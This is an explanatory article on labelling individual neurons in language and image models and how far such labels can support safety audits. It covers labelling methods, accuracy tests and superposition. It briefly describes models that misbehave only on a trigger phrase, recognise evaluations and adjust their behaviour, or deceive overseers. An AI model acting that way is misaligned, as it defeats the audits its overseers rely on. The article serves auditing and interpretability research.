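# Can labelling individual neurons with concepts support safety audits of frontier AI models?

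## Units, labels and safety audits

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into breaking the network into parts, describing what each part does, and then checking the description. The obvious part to start with is the neuron, or unit, a single hidden element that produces one number for each input, and the obvious way to describe it is with a word or two for whatever makes that number large.

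If researchers could label every neuron in a large language model with a concept, a safety auditor could look up "deception" or "nerve agents" and see which neurons carry those labels and when they are active. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer on a newer way of interpreting models, calls "a collection of neurons labeled cat, joy or deception" the naive picture of the field.

Most researchers gave that picture up some years ago. Many neurons seemed to fire for several unrelated things, a property known as polysemanticity, and the field moved on to units that a second network has to learn. In October 2026, however, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and most of his colleagues had misread the early evidence against neurons. The following month, he and others at Goodfire, an American AI startup, published a longer technical case. *Neurons as an Interpretable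 Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) argues that neurons are sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. Whether any of this helps an auditor depends on what a neuron does, what its label describes and what the auditor needs to know.

### What a neuron computes

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps an internal state, a long list of numbers called the residual stream. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the residual stream as a running sum. Each of the model's layers in turn adds two outputs to the list, one from an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and one from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token's list at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score for every token that could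 come next.

These neurons are the hidden units of the MLP. Each neuron multiplies every number in the residual stream by a separate weight and adds up the results. It then passes the sum through a nonlinearity, a function that maps low values to roughly zero and lets high ones through. The result is the neuron's activation. Each neuron also has an output vector, which is the same for every input. The neuron scales this vector by its activation and adds it back to the residual stream.

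Many current models, including Meta's Llama 3 family, use a slightly more complicated neuron that takes two readings, a "gate" and an "up" reading:

activation = SiLU(gate) × up

contribution to the residual stream = activation × output vector

The nonlinearity, SiLU, returns almost zero for strongly negative numbers and almost the number itself for large positive ones. With a gate reading of 3 and an up reading of −2, SiLU(3) is about 2.86, so the activation is 2.86 × −2, or about −5.7, and the neuron adds −5.7 times its output vector. If the gate reading is −6 instead, the activation shrinks to about 0.03 and the neuron adds almost nothing. The gate reading therefore mostly determines whether the neuron has much effect, and when it is positive, the activation has the same sign as the up reading. The two signs are the neuron's poles. They push the residual stream in opposite directions,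 and each can have its own meaning.

Why look at single neurons, when one could as well study any weighted mixture of them? Arora and colleagues point to the nonlinearity. The network applies it to each neuron separately, which gives training a reason to line concepts up with individual neurons. Once the MLP has mixed the neurons' contributions into the residual stream, nothing in the architecture favours one direction over another. (This is a hypothesis about why neurons might be meaningful, and it doesn't guarantee that any particular one is.)

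A concept label is a word or phrase stating what makes a unit fire. The standard examples come from image networks. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues studied a network trained to name the kind of place a photograph shows. They found a unit that responds to stairways, labelled "stairways", and another that responds to lamps, labelled "lamps", though the network's training labels covered only scenes.

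A neuron's label usually describes what activates it, which may or may not suggest what the neuron writes. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token "John" to the residual stream when the prompt concerns either the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron does this through its negative pole, so it adds its output vector with the sign reversed. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John, so someone searching a catalogue of such descriptions for "John" would miss it.

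### What a safety audit asks

A safety audit investigates whether a model has dangerous capabilities, hidden objectives or deceptive behaviour. For example, an audit might examine whether the model can give expert help with a biological weapon, whether training left it with a goal its developer never intended, or whether it misleads the people who supervise it. Developers investigate their own models before release. Outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research do some of this work, as do government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Anyone with access to a model can send it prompts, but reading its neurons requires access to its weights, the numbers set during training. For most frontier models, only the developer has that access by default.

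Most auditing is behavioural, meaning the auditor gives the model questions or simulated tasks and watches what it does. This provides the most direct evidence about behaviour, but it has two well-known gaps. First, an auditor can try only so many inputs, and a model that misbehaves only when it sees a particular phrase will pass any test that omits the phrase. Second, a model may recognise a test and adjust its behaviour, in which case more tests of the same kind won't help much. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's pre-release audit of its model Claude Opus 4.6, which found cases where the model appeared to believe it was being evaluated but did not say so.

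Both gaps are reasons to examine a model's internal computation. Arora and colleagues argue that a faithful account of this computation may reveal reasoning steps missing from the model's output, and that overseers could use it both during training and while the model is running.

On 6 July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois thereby became the first US state to require independent safety audits of frontier models. The requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. From 2028 they must hire an outside auditor every year, and the fee may not depend on the result.

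The Act requires developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and the auditor checks whether they comply with the Act's framework requirements, which is narrower than the phrase "safety audit" suggests. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) describes companies as having to confirm compliance with their own standards. The audit provision doesn't require anyone to examine a model's neurons. Two other provisions give developers a reason to want better evidence about what a model is doing. The first requires them to report certain incidents within 72 hours of having good grounds to believe that they happened. These include a model using deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. The second forbids materially false or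 misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith.

### Three jobs for a label

"Useful for audits" can mean several things, and a good deal of disagreement about neuron labels comes from people having different uses in mind.

The least demanding use of a neuron label is as a lead for further investigation. Suppose an auditor notices that a neuron labelled "concealing information" is active whenever a model discusses one particular company. She doesn't have to believe the label. She can write new prompts about the company, search the training data for it, or switch the neuron off and see whether the answers change. If the label is wrong, she has lost an afternoon. Even if the catalogue misses nine out of ten relevant neurons, the one it includes may be enough. The labels only need to lead her to real problems more often than her next best way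 of choosing where to look, for similar effort.

Using labelled neurons as a running detector is harder, because nobody investigates each alarm at length. The developer monitors one neuron, or a handful, while the model is in use and treats high activation as a warning. The label has to hold on inputs that nobody selected, and both missed cases and false alarms matter. This is especially difficult when the behaviour is rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves deception, and a neuron fires in 90% of those and 1% of the rest. Over a million conversations, it would flag 90 of the 100 deceptive ones and raise 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. An auditor following leads could tolerate that, but an operator who wanted to block conversations automatically would need at least a second check.

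Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, test neurons as detectors of harmful text and as an aid to an auditor looking for hidden behaviours. Neither role involves declaring a model safe.

An assurance claim is a statement that a model lacks some dangerous property. It is harder to support than the other two and also different in kind. One good example is enough to confirm a lead, which only suggests that something may be there, whereas a single missed mechanism can make an assurance claim false. The labels therefore have to be accurate, and the auditor also needs reason to think that every way the model could have the property would have shown up under some label she checked.

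In the Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that researchers may be able to make sense of some of what a neuron does, but worries that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture. He gives a deliberately silly example in which a neuron that recognises pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks. Both labels could be correct, and an auditor reading them one at a time would see nothing wrong. Labels can still give auditors leads to investigate, but this problem is the main obstacle to using them as assurance that a model is safe.

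### The argument in five premises

The strongest hope is that an auditor could search a catalogue of labelled neurons, find nothing dangerous active, and conclude that the model lacks the trait she was looking for. That conclusion follows only if five things are true.

1. **Units have one main meaning.** Each neuron, or at least each pole of a neuron, fires for one concept that a person can recognise. If a neuron fires for tax law and also for poisons, then seeing it active tells the auditor little until she works out which of the two is responsible.

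2. **Labels are correct.** The word in the catalogue matches what makes the neuron fire, including on inputs that the labeller never tried. A neuron can have a single clear meaning and still carry the wrong label, for instance because every picture of a boat in the labeller's collection also contained water.

3. **Dangerous traits correspond to labels.** There is some neuron, or some readable set of neurons, whose activity goes with the model's deceiving someone or drawing on hazardous knowledge. A neuron that fires when the model reads a spy novel is about deception in a sense, but the auditor needs one that fires when the model itself deceives.

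4. **The catalogue is complete enough.** Labellers have covered so much of the model, at a cost somebody is willing to pay, that an important neuron is unlikely to be among those left out. GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model and a small one by current standards, has 307,200 neurons, and the Hindustan Times article speaks of millions in frontier models.

5. **Labels survive further training.** Developers keep training models after the first version exists, and the labels have to stay true when they do, or someone has to redo them. Bau and colleagues show a unit that detected dogs until its network went through retraining to classify scenes, after which it detected waterfalls.

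The jobs depend on these premises to different degrees. Labels can still provide leads when all five premises partly fail, as long as enough labels are good enough to be worth following. A detector needs the first three premises to hold to a high standard, but only for the few neurons it monitors, and it needs the fifth to hold for as long as it is in use. It doesn't need a full catalogue. An assurance claim needs every premise to hold across the whole model. Because the claim fails if any premise fails, strong evidence for one can't make up for weak evidence for another.

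## How a unit gets its label

A neuron has no label when training ends, so someone has to add one. Nearly every method shows the network many inputs, records how strongly the neuron responds to each, and looks for a concept that distinguishes the inputs with strong responses from the rest. The methods differ in where the concepts come from and in how they measure the match between a concept and the neuron's responses. Both choices affect how far an auditor can trust the label.

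### Network Dissection

The simplest full version of the procedure is still the one that Bau and colleagues applied to image networks in 2017. They started from a category sample set, a collection of inputs that people have sorted in advance by the concepts they contain. Their set, Broden, merges five existing image collections and covers about 1,200 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. For most of these, Broden marks the exact pixels that belong to the concept, but scene and texture labels apply to the whole image. A pixel can carry several labels, so one on the leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

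The units in these networks are convolutional, so each one scans the image and produces a coarse grid of activations, one per position, instead of a single value. Bau and colleagues label each unit in four steps.

1. Run every Broden image through the network and find the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. The unit counts as firing wherever it is above that level.
2. Enlarge the grid of activations to the size of the image and mark all the pixels where the unit fires. The marked area is the unit's mask.
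3. Compare the mask with the area that people marked for each concept, over all the images together, and compute a score known as intersection over union (IoU).
4. Give the unit the concept with the highest score, provided that the score is above 0.04. A unit that clears this cut-off counts as a detector for the concept.

The score is the size of the overlap divided by the size of everything that either area covers:

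IoU = (positions where the unit fires and the concept is present) / (positions where the unit fires, the concept is present, or both)

Suppose a unit fires on 1,000 positions, the concept covers 800, and they share 300. The union is 1,000 + 800 − 300 = 1,500 positions, subtracting 300 so that the shared positions aren't counted twice. The intersection over union (IoU) is therefore 300/1,500 = 0.20. A perfect match would score 1.

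This unit easily qualifies as a detector, even though 70% of its firing falls outside the concept and it misses more than 60% of the concept's area. Some of that mismatch arises because the grid is too coarse to follow the outline of a lamp. But the cut-off is also lenient. The same unit would still pass for this concept with only about 70 shared positions, when 93% of its firing could be on something else. Bau and colleagues wanted to compare whole networks, and they report that moving the cut-off changes the number of detectors but not how the networks rank. An auditor who relies on a single label needs a much better match than the 0.04 cut-off requires.

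"Network Dissection" checked its automatic labels against human judgement. Crowd workers looked at 15 image patches that activated a unit most strongly and decided whether a given phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network, the workers accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels that people had written. Both figures cover only the 194 of 256 units that people could interpret. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Units there respond to simple colours and textures, and Broden, the labelled image collection that the method uses, had too few words for them. When the right word is missing from the collection, the method picks the nearest one. For example, it labelled one unit "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines".

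Labelling single units makes sense only if they match concepts better than random mixtures of units do. Earlier researchers had reported that random mixtures looked just as meaningful. To test this, Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of the same units. This is a rotation, like turning the axes of a graph without moving the points, and it loses no information because it can be exactly undone. The mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original units did, and partial rotations produced smaller drops.

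So training produced the match between units and concepts, and an arbitrary set of axes would match concepts less closely. This fits Arora and colleagues' argument that a separate nonlinearity on each neuron encourages concepts to line up with neurons. But the comparison was with random directions, so a deliberate search might still find directions that match concepts better than the units do. The comparison also doesn't show that each unit has one meaning, because a unit can pass the cut-off for several concepts and the method keeps only the best match.

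### From images to text

The method carries over to language models, with passages in place of images and tokens in place of pixels. The labeller sorts passages into categories such as tax law, poisons or French, runs them through the model and records the neuron's activation at every token. She then computes the IoU as before. If the categories apply to whole passages, she can count a passage as a hit when the neuron fires on any token in it. If the model's neurons have two poles, she has to do this once for each pole.

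It is hard to sort passages so that they differ only in subject. Passages about poisons also differ from passages about tax law in vocabulary, length, tone and other ways, so a neuron that responds to chemical names or to warnings could score well on "poisons". Photographs pose the same problem, because those that show boats usually also show water, but a labeller can at least outline the boat.

*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) describes problems with two common ways of choosing the text. A researcher can write a few prompts by hand from a template, but everything except the concept is then fixed, so the result may hold only for that template. She can instead collect real passages that contain the concept, but these also vary in every other respect, and nobody has recorded how. The model may have seen some of them in training, and there is no matching set of passages without the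 concept to subtract as a baseline.

### Explain, simulate, score

A list of categories also limits labels to concepts someone thought of beforehand. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues avoided this by having OpenAI's GPT-4 write the labels for neurons in the much older GPT-2 XL.

GPT-4 first receives the passages that activate the neuron most strongly, with the activation next to each token, and writes a short explanation of what they have in common. It then uses only the explanation to predict how strongly the neuron will fire on each token of a set of passages, on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly, and around 0 if the explanation doesn't help predict the activations.

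The researchers ran this on every neuron in the model. In announcing the work, OpenAI reported that over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8 and that the vast majority scored poorly. GPT-4 also wrote worse explanations than people did. The researchers acknowledged that an explanation describes a correlation over the text they used, so even one with a high score could fail on a different kind of text. They thought techniques like theirs had a long way to go before they could reveal behaviours such as dishonesty.

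The best-known successor is *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), from Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for examining AI models. Choi, Huang and colleagues kept the loop but generated many candidate labels for each neuron and used the score to choose among them. For one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the candidates included "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", which scored 0.01, and "tokens with specific capitalized letters", which scored 0.28. The highest-scoring label, at 0.86, was a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB". Someone skimming the passages might find all three labels reasonable and could tell which was best only from the scores.

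Choi and colleagues released labels for all 458,752 neurons in the model, with a separate label for each pole. In their comparison, the automatic labels averaged 0.61 and hand-written ones 0.55. The automatic labels had an advantage, since each had been chosen over two dozen others using the same kind of score and the human labels had not.

More recent methods give a neuron several labels or also describe its effects. *NeuronScope* (2026) breaks an initial broad explanation into parts, groups the parts into distinct meanings, and revises each meaning according to how the neuron responds. *ADAG* (2026) applies the simulate-and-score method to a neuron's effects as well as its inputs. A language model reads a description of what the neuron promotes and suppresses, and predicts, on a scale from −10 to 10, how the neuron will affect each of several possible continuations of a prompt. A catalogue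 that described both inputs and effects would be more likely to catch a neuron like the one that writes "John", which a description of inputs alone misses.

### Testing labels on new inputs

All these methods look for a pattern in existing text or images. A labeller can also create new inputs to test a proposed label.

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) labels neurons in image networks. For each neuron, it starts with a scored list of ten object names, five that already activate the neuron strongly and five picked at random. A language model reads the list and proposes a new concept. An image generator draws five pictures of the concept, and the neuron's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model proposes one last general concept based on the three highest-scoring ones, and the concept with the highest score overall becomes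 the label. One neuron's list began with entries such as "pool table" and "dumbbell", and its final label was "weightlifting", which was not among the starting words. On average, a quarter of the neurons received a label that was not in the starting vocabulary.

The loop's result depends on its starting words. If a neuron has several meanings, the loop may follow one and miss the rest. For a neuron related to graduation clothes, the starting words were so far off that the loop never found the concept. The loop also needs an image generator that can draw the concept, which Zaigrajew and colleagues expect to be a problem in fields such as medical imaging.

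Wilam's method does something similar for language models but works in the opposite direction. It starts from a concept and measures how much every neuron responds to it. The concepts are elements of the programming language Python, and the model is OpenCoder-1.5B, a small code-writing model with 147,456 neurons. For each concept, a program generates three sets of prompts. For the word "for", which opens a loop in Python, they are:

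- Set A, in which "for" opens a loop.
- Set B, in which the same word appears in some other role, for example inside a comment or as part of a name.
- Set C, which is ordinary code chosen without regard to loops.

Everything around the word (the names, the length of the prompt, the neighbouring code) varies at rates that Wilam measured in about 250,000 real Python files. Roughly, each neuron then gets one number:

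profile entry = (average activation on A − average activation on B) / usual spread of the neuron's activation on C

Subtracting the average on set B removes the neuron's response to the word itself, leaving its response to loops. Dividing by the spread, which is how much the neuron's activation typically varies on ordinary code, makes neurons comparable. If a neuron averages 3.0 on A and 1.0 on B, and its spread is 0.8, its entry is (3.0 − 1.0) / 0.8 = 2.5. The spread is measured at similar positions in the prompt because a neuron ordinarily behaves differently on, say, a keyword and a punctuation mark. The list of entries, one per neuron, is the calibrated concept profile.

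Wilam generates sets A and B twice with different surroundings to measure how much the profile varies by chance. The two versions agreed closely, with a median cosine similarity of 0.986 across 188 Python elements, where 1 means identical up to scale. The method includes nine checks, two of which are pass-or-fail. One pass-or-fail check shuffles the prompts between A and B and tests whether a profile still appears. The real profile was at least seven times larger than the 95th percentile of the shuffled ones for all 31 elements tested this way.

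This is much more careful than glancing at the passages that activate a neuron most, and it also shows how much depends on the labeller's choices. Changing the mix of surrounding code typically moved a profile by more than twice the chance variation. Using a coarser definition of ordinary behaviour changed which neurons ranked highest, with the old and new lists typically overlapping by 73% to 87%. Even "for" was too coarse a concept. Python uses the word both in loops and in comprehensions, a compact way of building lists, and the top neurons for the two uses overlapped by only about a quarter, compared with 5% expected by chance and 87% for two readings of the same use.

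A high entry doesn't justify labelling the neuron "for loop" either. Wilam counts the top 5% of neurons as carriers of each element, and these neurons tend to carry many other elements too. The method provides no information about concepts that nobody tested, and Wilam explicitly doesn't claim that neurons are concepts. Python's grammar also determines whether a piece of code contains a loop, while few of the concepts that matter to a safety auditor have comparable rules.

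### Why a label can look right and be wrong

A neuron catalogue shows each label next to a few passages that fit it well. These passages are weaker evidence for the label than they seem, because they are the ones that activate the neuron most strongly, and the label was usually written from passages like them. They don't show what else activates the neuron, or how often the concept appears without activating it.

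EleutherAI, an open-source research group, gives the example of a unit that fires on "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" fits every strong example but is too broad, because the unit doesn't fire on most uses of the word. The label "stop after don't" is too narrow, because it leaves out "won't". Someone who saw only the few passages that activate the unit most strongly might write either label.

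Choi and colleagues write their labels from each neuron's strongest activations. They acknowledge that these labels may not describe weaker activations, and that the behaviour an investigator wants to understand sometimes depends on those. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) used crowdsourcing to compare five ways of labelling neurons in image models. It found that methods focused on the strongest activations produced overly specific labels, and that the one method fitted to the neuron's whole range of activity did best.

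The two errors need different tests. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with a neuron that fires on pets. Given six pictures, the neuron fires on the two dogs and the cat, but not on the bear, the monkey or the flamingo.

| Label | Share of the neuron's firing that fits the label | Share of pictures fitting the label that fire the neuron | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
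| dog | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| animal | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A labeller who looks only at strong activations is measuring the second column, where "animal" scores as well as "pet". Testing a label only on newly generated pictures of the proposed concept measures the third column, where "dog" and "pet" score equally well. IoU penalises both labels that are too broad, like "animal", and labels that are too narrow, like "dog".

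A label that is slightly too broad can be badly misleading when the concept is rare. Suppose a neuron labelled "deception" has the same hit and false-alarm rates as the detector described earlier, 90% and 1%. An auditor tests it on 500 deceptive passages and 500 honest ones, and it fires on 450 of the deceptive passages and 5 of the honest ones. About 99% of the passages it fires on are deceptive, so she might reasonably think the label is excellent.

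She then runs it on ordinary text, where one passage in 1,000 is deceptive. In 100,000 passages, the neuron fires on 90 of the 100 deceptive ones and on 1% of the other 99,900, which is 999 passages. Only 90 of the 1,089 passages it fires on are deceptive, or about 8%. For at least half of them to be deceptive, it could fire on no more than about one honest passage in 1,100.

An auditor looking for leads might still be happy with this neuron, since the passages it flags are about 80 times as likely to be deceptive as passages she picks at random. The danger is in quoting the result from the balanced test as if it described the neuron in use. Some ways of scoring a label hide the difference completely. Balanced accuracy, which averages the neuron's success rate on deceptive passages (90%) and on honest ones (99%), is 94.5% in both cases. The IoU falls from 0.89 to 0.08. (Even 0.08 would clear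 the cut-off that Bau and colleagues used for calling a unit a detector.)

### How accurate the labels turn out to be

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL soon after their release. They drew 300 neurons from the roughly 1,700 whose labels had scored at least 0.8, about the top 0.6% of the catalogue. For each neuron, they used a language model to write sentences containing words that matched the label and checked whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large body of text for words that made the neuron fire and checked whether those words matched the label.

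The neurons fired on 64% of the words that matched their labels, and only 50% of the words they fired on matched their labels. Combining the two gives an F1 score of 0.56 out of 1. Labels assigned to neurons at random scored zero, so GPT-4's labels did contain information. But a neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" and not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Another, labelled as responding to names of mathematicians, scientists and artists, fired on Einstein, missed Stephen Hawking, and fired in a sentence about a software engineer.

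The test is harsh because Huang and colleagues treated any activation above zero as firing, so a weak response counted as much as a strong one. GPT-2 XL and GPT-4 are also old models, and a current labeller would probably do better. The more lasting result is that GPT-4's scores did not predict which labels within this top group would do better on the new test (the correlation was −0.1).

Huang and colleagues explain how this can happen. The original score came from ten passages, five with the strongest activations and five random ones. Imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The five strongest passages all contain "2000", so they fit. The mistake can show up only if one of the five random passages happens to contain "2001". If one passage in 10,000 does, the chance is about 5 in 10,000. A label that is wrong about half of what it covers will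 therefore almost always get a perfect score. (Huang and colleagues also found no evidence that changing one of these neurons altered the model's answers in the way its label would suggest.)

Oikarinen and colleagues tested the scores themselves by damaging labels known to suit their neurons. In the missing-labels test, they randomly deleted half of the marks showing which inputs contain the concept, which makes the label too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they added marks to random inputs until the number of marks doubled, which makes the label too broad. Any sensible score should fall in both tests. The researchers ran the tests on real neurons from image and language models and on idealised neurons, and required a score to fall for more than 90% of neurons in every version.

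Only five of the 18 measures they tried passed: IoU, F1, cosine similarity, correlation over all the inputs, and the area under the precision-recall curve, which is designed for rare concepts. When they computed correlation in the style of Bills and colleagues, with half the sample taken from the strongest activations, doubling the label's coverage lowered the score for only 60% of neurons. Choi and colleagues weight the sample even more heavily towards strong activations, with 20 top passages for every five random ones. The scores in both catalogues are therefore poor at catching labels that are too broad, the fault that causes false alarms. The image-labelling method of 2017 used a sounder measure than the language-model methods that followed it, although it needs inputs that people have already marked.

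Random damage is artificial, but Oikarinen and colleagues got nearly the same results when they replaced labels with real broader categories. They describe the two tests as a minimum that a measure should meet, so passing them doesn't make a measure reliable. Most of the failures happened because the measures stop responding to extra labels when a concept is rare, which is a serious problem for an auditor interested in rare behaviour.

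The newest image methods have only partly escaped these problems. Zaigrajew and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.95 for LINE's labels, against 0.84 for the best older method. AUC is the chance that a picture of the labelled concept activates the neuron more than a control picture does, and it is unaffected by how rare the concept is. They point out that AUC doesn't pass all of Oikarinen and colleagues' tests, so they also measured correlation over a whole collection of real images. LINE ranked first overall among the four methods compared, but its average correlation was only about 0.05. The low correlation may be partly noise, since a second AI model estimated how well each picture fitted each label. Still, an auditor who saw only the AUC would get a very different idea of how well the labels describe the neurons than one who also saw the correlation.

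Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, also generate new pictures of each proposed concept and count how many activate the neuron strongly. In one widely used image network, 45% to 58% of the pictures did so for labels from earlier methods, compared with 86% for labels from their own method. The lower scores are a useful warning about the earlier labels. The 86% is harder to interpret, because their method discards labels that do badly on this same test, and because the test checks only whether pictures of the concept activate the neuron, not whether other pictures do too. A neuron that responds to pets in general but is labelled "dog" would pass perfectly, because every generated picture would show a dog and none would show a cat. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that, for this reason, tests based on generated inputs favour labels that are too specific.

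Showing the labeller near misses helps it avoid labels that are too broad. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) does this for 200 image neurons by pairing the pictures that activate each neuron with contrasting pictures. One neuron responded to pictures of women in varied settings, and its contrasting pictures mostly showed men. Given both sets, the labelling model identified women as the concept, but given only the activating pictures, it tended to produce labels such as "human activity". Across 600 labels, adding the contrasting pictures raised the number of distinct labels from 390 to 529.

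People use catalogue labels without checks of this kind. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), an exploratory audit of how that model handles ethical questions, relies on Transluce's neuron labels and on groups of neurons with AI-written titles. The researchers state that they did not verify individual labels on their moral prompts, and that the scoring covers the labels but not the group titles. They use both to sort the activity they measured, which is about as much as unverified labels can support, and they don't claim that any neuron performs moral reasoning.

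## Whether a unit has one meaning

A short label can describe a neuron well only if the neuron's meaning can be stated briefly. Most labelling methods are designed as if this were always true, and return the single best-scoring phrase however many meanings the neuron has. From about 2020, most interpretability researchers thought that a large share of neurons had several meanings. Some of the evidence for this view now looks weak, and newer measurements suggest that more neurons have a single meaning than researchers had thought, although they still disagree about what should count as one meaning.

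### Polysemanticity and superposition

A neuron is polysemantic if it fires strongly for two or more unrelated concepts. Researchers have observed polysemanticity, and superposition is a hypothesis about why it happens. Under this hypothesis, a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept with a combination of neurons that overlaps with others. People often confuse polysemanticity with superposition, and *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, was written after two conversations in which someone did so.

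*The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) calls a concept "polytopic" when several neurons jointly represent it. An auditor can face this problem without also facing neurons that have several meanings, or the reverse. For example, if ten neurons all fire for poisons and for nothing else, each has one meaning, but the concept is polytopic.

To see how superposition works, suppose a layer has two neurons and has to store three concepts: tax law, poisons and French. Each concept gets a direction, a pair of numbers for how much it adds to each neuron's activation:

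- tax law: (1, 0)
- poisons: (−0.5, 0.87)
- French: (−0.5, −0.87)

On a graph with one axis per neuron, these are three arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart. When a passage contains several concepts, their numbers add up. To work out how strongly a concept is present, a later layer multiplies each activation by the concept's own number for that neuron and adds the results. For any concept A, this gives:

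reading of A = strength of A + sum over every other concept B of (strength of B × overlap of A and B)

The overlap between two directions is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and it is zero when the directions are at right angles. With two neurons, only two directions can be at right angles to each other, so a third concept has to overlap with at least one of the others. Here every pair overlaps by −0.5, which adds extra terms, called interference, to each reading.

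| Concepts in the passage | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Tax law reading | Poisons reading | French reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax law | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Poisons | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Tax law and poisons | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the later layer treats negative readings as zero, it recovers the concept exactly when a passage contains only one. When a passage contains two, it recovers each at half its strength. A French passage about the taxation of poisons contains all three concepts but leaves both neurons at zero, as if it contained none. The arrangement works well only when the concepts rarely occur together, which is true of most pairs of concepts.

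Suppose an auditor looks only at neuron 1 and sees an activation of −0.5. The passage could be about poisons or in French, and she can't tell which without neuron 2. She also couldn't have guessed that poisons and French would both make neuron 1 negative, because they are unrelated. Training could just as well have paired French with tax law. If superposition is common, knowing one of a neuron's meanings tells her almost nothing about the others.

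Polysemantic neurons can also exist without superposition. Suppose two neurons represent only two concepts, with directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both concepts, but the directions are at right angles, so the concepts don't interfere. A neuron may also respond to two things that seem unrelated only because nobody has noticed what they share. A polysemantic neuron is therefore weak evidence for superposition, and much of the recent argument is about whether researchers gave it too much weight.

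### Why researchers gave up on neurons

Much of the early evidence came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes the attempt to reverse engineer this network as the original project of mechanistic interpretability, and polysemantic neurons as the obstacle to it.

The standard example of a neuron with more than one meaning comes from *Zoom In* (2020), in which Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues reported a neuron that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The neuron could still have a single meaning if it detected something that cats and cars share, such as sleekness. The explainer *what are polysemantic neurons* points out that a sleekness neuron should also fire for snakes and ferrets, so one can generate many images that activate the neuron strongly and check whether any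 show those animals. According to the explainer, researchers ran experiments like this and found only cats and cars.

*Zoom In* also described a circuit (a group of neurons and the connections between them) in which a car feature in one layer seemed to spread into several dog neurons in the next. The researchers interpreted this as superposition, with the car feature stored across neurons that also served other functions so that a later layer could recover it.

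*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) offered a theory of superposition. The Astral Codex Ten explainer *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* summarises the reasoning. A network with 1,000 neurons and one concept per neuron could represent at most 1,000 concepts, which isn't many if a dog's face and particular kinds of dog each count as separate concepts. Two neurons can represent five concepts if the concepts' directions point to the corners of a pentagon. Adding corners makes room for more concepts but raises the risk of confusion, so that "dog" and "heart" together might look like "apple". This explained why superposition could benefit a network despite that risk. However, the paper studied small, simplified models, which couldn't settle how much superposition occurs in a large language model.

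Two results from 2023 seemed to show that most neurons have no single clear meaning. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding". The study rated neurons in a small one-layer language model, and Cammarata recounts that the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Cammarata's own project at OpenAI, which had GPT-4 label neurons in GPT-2 XL, found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

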